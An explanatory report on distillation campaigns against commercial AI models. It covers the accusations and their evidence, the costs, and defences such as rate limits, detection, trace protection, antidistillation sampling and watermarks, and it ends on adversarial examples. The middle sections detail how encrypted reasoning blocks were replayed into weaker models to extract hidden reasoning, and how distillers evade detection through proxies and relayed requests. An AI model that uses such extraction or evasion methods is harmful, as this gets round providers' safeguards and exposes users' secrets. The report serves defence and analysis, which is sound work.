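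OpenAI concludes that protecting traces may limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results support a weak form of that claim. Attackers with a lot of computing power are often the most worrying, so an advantage at high levels of compute matters. But a rival that trains on ordinary outputs and then adds its own reinforcement learning may lose little without the traces. The study also compares two distilled students, so it measures the extra value of exact traces, not the total value of copying. Outsiders can't repeat it with OpenAI's models because OpenAI keeps the traces secret, but they can run similar comparisons with open-weight teachers, as Griot and colleagues did.

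### The reported campaigns

Public accusations of distillation multiplied in 2026. In February, Google reported a campaign to clone Gemini, which The Decoder covered in *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, and Anthropic accused three Chinese developers. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to US senators, which Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the exact figures.

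Three more disclosures followed in September. On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). On 10 September Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The details in the table come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI published "Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign", which Johnson (2026) covered for a cybersecurity news site in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

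| Accuser and date | Accused | Claimed scale | Claimed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February (The Decoder) | Companies and researchers | Over 100,000 requests in one campaign | Trying to clone Gemini |
| Anthropic, 23 February (Anthropic) | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges (150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million) from about 24,000 accounts | Collecting reasoning, coding and tool use; grading |
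| Anthropic, June (Lawfare) | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges from over 25,000 accounts, 22 April to 5 June | Distilling Claude for Alibaba's Qwen laboratory |
| US agencies, 8 September (NSA, CISA and FBI) | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 | Distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Anthropic, 10 September (Infobae) | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts, May to July | Making Claude write out its reasoning with one fixed instruction |
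| Same report (Infobae) | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July | Relaying customers' requests to Claude; recovering traces |
| Same report (Infobae) | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July | Relaying requests from users of coding tools |
| Same report (unwire.hk) | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days, June to July | Extracting and cleaning traces |
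| Same report (unwire.hk) | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days, March to April | Replaying sessions of its own model |
| Same report (unwire.hk) | SenseTime, MiniMax | No count | Buying Claude transcripts from data vendors (SenseTime); running a proxy service through a shell company (MiniMax) |
| OpenAI, 30 September (Johnson) | People linked to Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 16,000 requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July; 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July | Getting models to transcribe encrypted reasoning, through a flaw that OpenAI has since repaired |

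These figures can't be added together, because Anthropic's two claims about Alibaba overlap in time. The later claim covers five times as many exchanges but only a seventh as many accounts. Anthropic may have grouped the accounts differently the second time. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the accounts in the September count all used the same fixed prompt, which is why Anthropic treated them as one operation.

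Relaying requests creates a separate problem for customers. A person who used Moonshot's Kimi chatbot could have received Claude's answer under Kimi's name, while Anthropic received the question. The relayed material included live login details for a Russian government database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Relaying also gives the developer realistic prompts with no extra effort. Some of the exchanges in the totals therefore answered a customer's request first, whatever the developer later did with them.

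### What 16 million exchanges would cost

Anthropic's February figure of 16 million exchanges sounds expensive, but the cost depends heavily on how long the answers were. For N exchanges with an average of t output tokens, at a price of p dollars per million tokens:

cost = N × t × p / 1,000,000

The table's three lengths are assumptions, and so is its lower price, $15, for a mid-priced model. The higher price, $50, comes from Exame, citing Fortune, and is for output from Claude Fable, a more expensive model that Anthropic released after the February campaigns.

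| Output tokens per exchange | Total output tokens | Cost at $15 per million | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 billion | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| 2,000 | 32 billion | $480,000 | $1.6 million |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $2.4 million | $8 million |

Input tokens would add to this cost because coding agents resend a long history with every request. At an assumed $3 per million, 20,000 input tokens per exchange would come to another $960,000. But the agencies report that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A reasonable guess for the total is half a million to a few million dollars, which a large AI company can easily afford, so higher prices alone would not deter it.

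The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. According to DeepSeek's own technical report, the figure covers only the final training run of its V3 model, so it does leave out a good deal. But by the same arithmetic, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost only $4,500 at 2,000 tokens each and the lower price, or $75,000 on the table's most expensive assumptions. DeepSeek may have bought much more from other providers, or from Anthropic without detection. Even so, the real saving would be the research that the answers made unnecessary, which can't be calculated from what DeepSeek paid for them.

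### How far the evidence goes

Those who accuse a company of distillation usually claim that it sent the requests, got useful outputs and trained a model on them, and that the model improved as a result. The accusers have published more support for the first claim than for the others.

Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. The case against MiniMax is strongest because Anthropic watched the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account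 of its logs, but if it is accurate, it is good evidence that MiniMax intended to train on Claude's outputs. It doesn't show how much better MiniMax's model became.

OpenAI offered less evidence. Johnson notes that its post gives no technical evidence linking the core cluster to Moonshot, and that OpenAI declined to provide more "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI described the extraction attempts as "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. The 16,000 requests on the two peak days averaged only four per user. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that the campaign may have helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3. But Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the peak, so at most the low-volume activity of early July could have contributed to that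 version, though the campaign could have contributed more to later ones.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of the gain. An exchange may be a complete solution to a hard problem or one small step in a coding session. If a session takes 50 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges amount to 260,000 sessions. The s1 team needed only 1,000 examples, so the campaign of 100,000 requests that Google reported could have done more for a rival than a much larger one full of repetitive prompts. If SenseTime bought transcripts, as alleged, a provider's logs would not show them as SenseTime's traffic.

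### Dates in the agencies' advisory

The agencies make the broadest claims. They say that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. They also write that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but most of those models came out after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" existed by then. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May.

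DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions, but that explains only part of the list. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled them by the middle of the year. Either the period or the list is wrong. This doesn't clear DeepSeek, but the list isn't evidence of how it built the original R1.

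The section on Moonshot should also be read with caution. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so distilling it doesn't require fake accounts. The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says that only one misuse case in its September report involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the press accounts link Fable to Zhipu, which gave up and turned to an older model. Anthropic's report covers only a selection of cases, so the agencies may know of others, but anyone relying on the K3 claim should still look for a second source.

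The accusers' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Just Security, a law and policy journal, treats OpenAI's disclosures to Congress about DeepSeek as corroboration of Anthropic's. Each company observed its own service separately, but the developers also share indicators with one another and with the authorities, so the advisory may partly repeat what they reported. They have an interest in the outcome too. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restrictions on exports of advanced chips, which would also hold back its competitors.

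### Replies and a charge of hypocrisy

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, called the accusations groundless and an attempt to smear China, according to unwire.hk. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the Ministry of Commerce replied to the agencies on 9 September. The ministry said the charges had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Moonshot had already denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation.

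The point about neutrality doesn't rebut the accusation, because the accusers agree that distillation is often legitimate. They object to false accounts, evasion of regional limits and breaches of their terms of use. The complaint about missing facts is stronger against OpenAI's post, which gives no evidence for its attribution, than against Anthropic's February report.

Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. The Decoder mocked Google and OpenAI for complaining of data theft. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The criticism is a fair reason to have less sympathy for the developers, and it weakens any claim that they have a natural right to their models' answers. It doesn't affect whether the campaigns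 took place. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is still different from reading a public page, though downloading pirated books is hardly better. For a company that has to protect a model, the dispute mainly affects how much help it can expect from courts and the public.

### Whether students lose the teacher's safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum all argue that unauthorised distillation endangers the public as well as their profits, because the student model gets the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. The argument rests partly on the fact that many safeguards are separate from the model, such as classifiers on the provider's servers that screen requests and answers, staff who investigate suspicious accounts, and bans. A student trained on the teacher's answers can't acquire these safeguards.

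A student model may not learn to refuse dangerous requests as its teacher does. It can learn this from examples of refusals, but a distiller has no reason to ask for many and will probably filter out any it gets. A student can also absorb traits of its teacher that the training data doesn't openly show, so some caution might carry over, though this can't be relied on.

The argument also depends on dangerous abilities passing to the student even though the teacher refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI plausibly suggests that a student trained on thousands of harmless answers about finding and fixing software flaws may also become better at exploiting them. The internal study gives this some support, since fine-tuning on the exact traces from defensive work usually raised the student's scores on cybersecurity tests.

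A developer whose student model doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards can still add refusal training and classifiers of its own. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to produce "censorship-safe" answers to political questions, so DeepSeek evidently wanted some restrictions. Whether a Chinese developer guards against biological or cyber misuse depends on its own choices, even if it has distilled another company's model. The argument about lost safeguards is stronger when the developer publishes the student's weights, because users can then fine-tune away its refusals. But users can do that to every capable open-weight model, including those that American companies publish.

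The added danger from distillation is therefore the extra ability it gives a model that lacks adequate protection. An evaluator could measure this danger by testing the same student before and after distillation on how well it performs dangerous tasks and how often it refuses them. OpenAI's study addresses ability, but an evaluator would have to test refusals on the version of the student that its developer releases.

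## Detect and hinder unauthorised copying

A student model can train on any answer that a customer can read, so a provider can't rule out distillation while it sells access. The provider can make its answers harder to collect in bulk and less useful for training. It can also mark them to prove later where a student's abilities came from. That proof may support a lawsuit or a ban, but the student will still have those abilities.

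### Identity checks and rate limits

A provider can first try to stop a distiller at sign-up, by asking for a payment card, a company registration or an identity document. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. After the campaigns it reported in February 2026, it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI strengthened its sign-up controls after the July campaign, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Special programmes usually serve people with little money or paperwork, so stricter checks are hardest on students and small firms.

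Rate limits cap how much one account can collect. A distiller who wants R requests a day under a limit of L per account needs R / L accounts. Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that the campaign attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A daily limit of 200 requests per account would have forced the operators to run about 15,000 accounts, but it would also have blocked honest developers whose coding agents make more than 200 calls a day. No usable limit would catch the campaign that OpenAI reported, in which users averaged four requests each over the two peak days.

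The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to monitor accounts for heavy use relative to the subscription price, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. These signs could also come from a team sharing one subscription or a keen programmer in their first week.

Resellers undermine all of these checks. The agencies describe a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", through which a laboratory can buy access without appearing as a customer. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replace each banned account with a new one. According to the agencies, distillers also switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one.

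### Detecting prompts and networks of accounts

A provider can seldom detect distillation from a single prompt. In Anthropic's example, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, a request that a legitimate customer such as a bank might well make. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic runs classifiers that search its traffic for such patterns, including requests to write out reasoning. Other tools compare accounts. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

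Many honest customers use models in ways that resemble unauthorised copying. An insurer may run one prompt over 50,000 claims, and a university laboratory may put the same test questions to a model every week from thirty accounts. Some customers distil a model with the provider's permission. Detection also requires the provider to analyse its customers' prompts, and perhaps to store them, which a hospital or law firm may not accept.

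Distillers can also disguise their traffic. The network of 20,000 accounts mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Relayed requests, such as those that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed to Claude, are even harder to recognise. Real people wrote them to get answers, so the provider can't tell from the wording alone what the relaying company plans to do with the replies.

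### Why most flagged accounts are honest

Distillers are rare among a provider's customers, so even a good detector mostly flags honest accounts. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a distiller, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest accounts. Among a million accounts, it would catch 95 of the 100 distillers and wrongly flag about 5,000 honest accounts. Only about 2 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers.

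In general, if π is the share of distillers, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged accounts that are distillers = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The same detector gives very different results in different groups of customers:

| Distillers among the accounts checked | Distillers flagged per million | Honest accounts flagged per million | Distillers among flagged accounts |
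|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 1 in 20 | 47,500 | 4,750 | 91% |

Automatically banning every flagged account in the first row would shut out more than 50 honest customers for each distiller. The distiller would soon have a new account, while an honest company might lose the model its product runs on. A flag should therefore lead to a milder response, such as a lower rate limit, a request for identification or a review by staff. Automatic bans make more sense for groups in which other evidence already indicates a higher share of distillers, such as new accounts that pay with a card from a known proxy network.

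A second test on the flagged accounts also helps. If it catches 80 per cent of the distillers among them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest accounts, 76 distillers and about 50 honest customers remain flagged. This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests flag high volume, the same honest heavy users will fail both.

According to OKDiario, OpenAI looks for coordinated campaigns and, once it confirms a violation, acts against the whole network of accounts. Each week it has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts. These totals show the scale of enforcement, but an outsider would also need to know how many of the accounts belonged to honest customers to judge its accuracy.

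### What no observer of queries can guarantee

Any detector that sees only requests has a ceiling on its accuracy. If P is the distribution of what honest accounts send and Q the distribution of what distillers send, then every possible detector satisfies

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when distillers and other users send the same mix of requests and 1 when their requests never overlap. The detector in the example would need a distance of at least 0.945. A distiller who relays ordinary users' questions brings the distance close to zero, and at zero the detector flags distillers as often as everyone else. A long record from one account makes differences easier to see, which gives distillers a reason to spread their requests over many accounts.

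A distiller may also escape detection when his queries are distributed differently from honest customers' queries, if finding the difference would take too much computation. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) proves this for models that a decision tree of manageable size can represent. The distiller disguises his queries so that the defence can't tell them from honest ones in a reasonable time. An efficient defence that lets honest customers query such a model freely therefore can't guarantee to stop extraction. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a well-studied problem in cryptography, is hard.

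The theorem covers small decision trees, so it doesn't show that every campaign against a large language model can escape detection. It does mean that nobody should expect a detection guarantee for every kind of model. It doesn't rule out defences that use other evidence, such as payment records, or that change what the model returns.

### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning trace leaves less for someone distilling the model to learn from each request, but it also takes away a way for honest users to find out why an answer went wrong. The loss of transparency has wider drawbacks too.

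A distiller can still train on reasoning traces that another model invents from the summaries and answers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), which exposed a flaw in how providers hide reasoning, cites an experiment that did this with 10,000 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A student model with 7 billion parameters scored 76.0 per cent on a mathematics test after training on the invented traces, compared with 68.4 per cent after training on answers alone. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a distiller can also ask a model to grade an answer and explain its method, which reveals how the model recognises errors and weighs different qualities.

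OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning but still explain their answers to ordinary questions. Classifiers check incoming requests for extraction attempts and check outgoing text, including what the model sends to other tools, for leaked reasoning. These checks can miss extraction attempts or leaks, and they could easily flag a harmless request, such as a teacher asking for every step of a proof.

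### How encrypted reasoning leaked

A model working through a long task needs its earlier reasoning at each new step. To avoid storing all of it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypted the reasoning and gave the encrypted block to the customer's software, which sent it back with the next request. The customer couldn't read the block, and the provider could detect any change to it. But the encryption didn't tie a block to the model, user or conversation that had produced it. In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green showed that customers could replay blocks out of order or in other conversations. He told the providers, but he says they didn't acknowledge any security implications.

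Panfilov and colleagues found that users could also submit other people's blocks, and that many blocks worked across models from the same provider. Strong models were trained extensively to keep their reasoning secret, but weaker models often had less of this training. The team gave a strong model's block to a weaker model, which could read it as its own earlier reasoning, and got it to write the reasoning out. They didn't need to break the encryption or overcome the strong model's refusals. At the prices of the time, decoding 10,000 long traces from Claude models would have cost about $720. Anthropic had already closed this route for the strongest of its models tested, Claude Fable 5, whose blocks didn't work in any other Claude model.

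Nobody outside the providers has the original reasoning, so the team checked the copies indirectly. They gave each model 120 programming problems, noted how many reasoning tokens the API reported, and had the same model count the tokens in the recovered text. The two numbers were close for most problems, so the weaker model probably wasn't only summarising, though it could have invented some passages of about the right length. The recovered text was also more detailed than the official summaries. The team considers the token counts a good sign of accuracy but accepts that they can't verify every word.

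The flaw also exposed people who had nothing to do with distillation. Developers often publish logs of their AI agents' work, including encrypted blocks that they can't read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such logs and decoded 315,320 blocks. A language model then searched the results for private information and found some in 328 of the logs, or 4.9 per cent. The private information from real users' sessions, not counting benchmark runs with fictional people, included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Secrets repeatedly leaked because users asked the model to clean up a session before sharing it, and the model listed in its hidden reasoning the secrets it had to remove.

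Of 704 private items from the real users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. The model may have drawn them from its stored memory of the user, or the user may have deleted them from the readable text. The weaker model may also have made some of them up. In each case, anyone publishing logs should remove the encrypted blocks first. Monitoring the strong model's traffic won't reveal an attacker who collects public logs, because that attacker never has to query the model.

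Distillers used the same weakness. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that Moonshot saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and had Claude turn it back into readable text in new sessions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity the company observed to the first week of July, about five weeks after Green's article. It says the operators manipulated interactions with the models and did not break the encryption or enter a database.

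### Repairs and OpenAI's test of them

The most thorough fix is to keep the reasoning on the provider's servers and give customers only a random reference number. This requires more storage and makes the API more complex. A provider that keeps using encrypted blocks can record the user and conversation in each block and reject the block anywhere else. It can also include a cryptographic hash of the preceding messages, so the block stops working if anyone changes them. Panfilov and colleagues warn that these strict rules may break useful features, such as switching models or compressing a long conversation.

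All three providers acknowledged the team's report, after which the attacks stopped working. OpenAI closed a route that let someone holding another user's block recover its contents. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a user edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed, so the model may have to repeat some work. Older models with weaker protection can't read the new models' reasoning, as IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* also reports.

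OpenAI measured the improvement itself, in an internal test with automated attacks from six models. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that they changed in response to the defences. One kind tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request and the other from the current one. If each attempt either yields one trace or fails, and the measured rates hold at scale, the figures also show how many attempts a distiller would need for 1,000 traces, the number of examples that sufficed to train the s1 model:

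| Target | Model | Average attack success rate | Attempts for 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | 54.0% | About 1,900 |
| Reasoning from an earlier request | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards | 0.2% | 500,000 |
| Reasoning from the current request | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | 22.9% | About 4,400 |
| Reasoning from the current request | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards | 0.9% | About 111,000 |

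A distiller who has to make 111,000 attempts is much more noticeable than one who needs 4,400, so even an imperfect barrier makes detection easier. But an average over six attackers can hide one that does much better, and skilled people might find approaches that the automated attacks missed. Both the model and the safeguards changed in this comparison, so it can't show how much each change contributed. An outside test would be more convincing.

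When OpenAI described the July campaign, it still had to bring versions of its models that partner companies host up to the same standard, and to add checks against leaks through tools. Encryption also has a limit that is harder to remove, because a model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. Anyone who can get the model to repeat that reasoning can therefore get round the encryption. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best.

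### Altering the answers that suspects receive

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A provider could leave out explanations, send the request to a weaker model or introduce small errors. A distiller who doesn't notice will train on worse data, whereas one who is banned will know they were detected and can open another account.

False alarms do more harm when a provider alters answers than when it bans accounts, because the customers affected don't know that they have anything to complain about. If 98 per cent of flagged accounts are honest, nearly all the altered answers go to honest customers. An engineer might build on code that the provider spoiled on purpose. Relayed requests could also expose other companies' users to altered answers. A person who asks Kimi a medical question could receive an answer that Anthropic had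 weakened for Moonshot. A provider that uses this defence should therefore withhold detail and never insert errors.

Careful distillers may still notice altered answers. The agencies say that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect in order to detect countermeasures. For code and mathematics, the checks that remove a teacher model's ordinary mistakes will also remove planted ones. Alterations have a better chance of surviving in essays or advice, where quality is harder to measure and honest customers are also less likely to notice a decline.

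### Antidistillation sampling

A provider could instead give every customer correct answers that are poor training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for reasoning traces that customers can see. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token, and the method favours those that would most harm a model trained on the traces.

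The provider doesn't have the student, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It calculates which change to the proxy's weights would make it worse at a set of test problems, and makes a slightly damaged copy by moving the weights a small distance ε in that direction. For each possible next token i, it then compares the two versions:

Δ(i) ≈ [log p(i, damaged proxy) − log p(i, original proxy)] / ε

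A token with a high Δ is one that the damaged version finds more likely. Training on that token pushes a student's weights towards the damage. The teacher therefore chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to

exp(log p(i, teacher) / τ + λΔ(i))

where τ is the usual temperature setting, which controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that τ is 1 and that the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.50, "thus" 0.40 and everything else 0.10. If λΔ is 0.5 for "thus" and 0 for the rest, the probabilities become about 0.40, 0.52 and 0.08. The trace still makes sense, but over thousands of tokens such shifts add up.

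Savani and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, students learned much less from these traces than from ordinary ones when the teacher was about equally accurate in both cases. A higher λ hurts the student more but eventually lowers the teacher's accuracy too, so honest customers get worse answers. The provider also has to run both versions of the proxy alongside the teacher for every token.

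*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) omits this calculation in the simplest version of its method. A language model follows written instructions to rewrite each trace before the customer sees it, keeping the answer correct. This made the traces much less useful for training student models, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved.

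Such results are promising for providers that want to show traces, but they depend on the distiller training on the traces he receives. He can instead have another model rephrase them, or discard them and write new ones from the correct answers. Neither defence helps much against a distiller who only asks for grades. Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning traces can help a student find correct solutions that it was previously unlikely to reach. A test that allows one attempt per problem could miss this gain, so evaluators measuring the damage should also give the student many attempts and count the problems it solves at least once.

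### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that its owner can detect with a secret key. In a well-known scheme by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software slightly raises the logits of the green ones. To test a text of T tokens, the owner counts the green tokens G and calculates

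z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 has z = 4.2, which would happen by chance only about once in 90,000 texts.

A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the tokens the watermark favours. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) could detect this preference when they had the student's weights, even if only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked. The probability of such a result arising by chance was below 1 in 100,000. Watermarking can have very little effect on honest users. In *Scalable Watermarking for Identifying Large Language Model Outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) report that Google tested its SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini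 responses, and users rated the watermarked answers about as highly as the others.

A distiller who expects a watermark can remove it. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) tested two methods: rephrasing the training data to target the watermark, and cancelling out the inherited preference when the finished student writes. Both eliminated the mark, and the second also kept most of what the student had learned. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tries to make marks last longer by using a proxy student to choose the tokens that should leave the strongest trace after training. It balanced detectability and answer quality better than earlier marks did.

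A watermark in a student model doesn't show how its developer obtained the teacher's text. Customers publish chatbot answers on the web, and another developer may collect them without opening an account. A provider can strengthen its case by using a separate watermark key for a group of suspicious accounts. If the student produces the tokens favoured by that key unusually often, its developer probably trained it on answers given to that group. The provider needs access to the student to run this test, preferably to its weights, so it can't easily test a model that a rival uses only internally.

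Fingerprints are features that identify a model, and a provider can plant them or look for existing ones. To plant one, it can give an unusual answer to a rare question when the user is suspected of training a student model on its outputs, then later ask the student the same question. This barely affects other customers, but the person training the student may filter the answer out or include too few examples for the student to learn it.

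Natural fingerprints need no preparation, but they are weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues note that some students resemble their teachers in how they respond and even in what they call themselves. A model can also learn either trait from public text. In an exploratory test, Panfilov and colleagues started Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a few words of Claude's recovered reasoning. K3 continued in a style closer to Claude's, and in some cases its visible answer was almost the same. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's traces, since a capable model tends to continue in whatever style it is given.

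### Sharing information between providers

A distiller who splits requests among four providers and several cloud platforms may look unremarkable on each. The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to share indicators such as network addresses, payment details and recurring prompts. Anthropic already shares indicators with cloud companies, among others, and OpenAI reported its findings about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels.

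Shared indicators can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags an honest company, all of them may shut it out, and the company may never learn which one made the error. Sharing also means that competitors exchange information about their customers. Indicators go out of date quickly too, because proxy networks keep replacing their accounts. A provider that receives an indicator should use it to choose which accounts to examine, and base any ban on its own evidence.

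Information about a technical flaw stays useful for longer. Green's warning in May applied to every provider that issued portable reasoning blocks, and fixing the flaw then would have protected them whichever accounts the distillers used. OpenAI now similarly warns other developers about any system whose reasoning can be moved or replayed.

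## Understand how adversarial inputs make a model fail

A single request with the right content can make a model fail, whereas copying a model takes thousands of requests. Researchers first studied such adversarial inputs in image classifiers, where the arithmetic is simple. Much of it carries over to language models that accept pictures or sound, but attacks on text need a different kind of search. Prompt injection often needs no mathematics, because a plainly worded sentence in the right place can be enough.

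### Small changes that add up

During training, software measures how the model's error would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker who has the weights can run nearly the same calculation on the input. He leaves the weights alone, works out how the error would change with each pixel, and alters the pixels to increase it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple version called the fast gradient sign method:

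η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast J changes with each pixel's value. The method keeps only the signs of these numbers, so the perturbation η makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same small amount ε. Adding η to the image produces the adversarial example.

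Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a dog if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.01. The attacker adds 0.01 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each pixel with a negative one. Every change now pushes the score upwards. With m for the average size of a weight and n for the number of pixels, the total shift is

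ε · m · n = 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0

A cat picture that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5, so the classifier labels it a dog. A person would see no difference, because a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because most of the changes would cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.01, random changes of plus or minus 0.01 would typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as the attack would. A model can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still fail against an attacker, so tests with random noise are a poor measure of its security.

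When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. A small neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent, so its confidence did not reveal the errors.

### Competing explanations

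Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason linear classifiers do. Developers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, and small changes to thousands of input values then add up. The success of an attack that assumes linearity supports this view.

A later test counts against the idea that models fail because they are nearly linear. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and behave exactly linearly within each one. If near-linearity explained the failures, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two lay in different regions, and that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Near-linearity therefore can't be the whole explanation, though small changes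 can still add up in a deep network.

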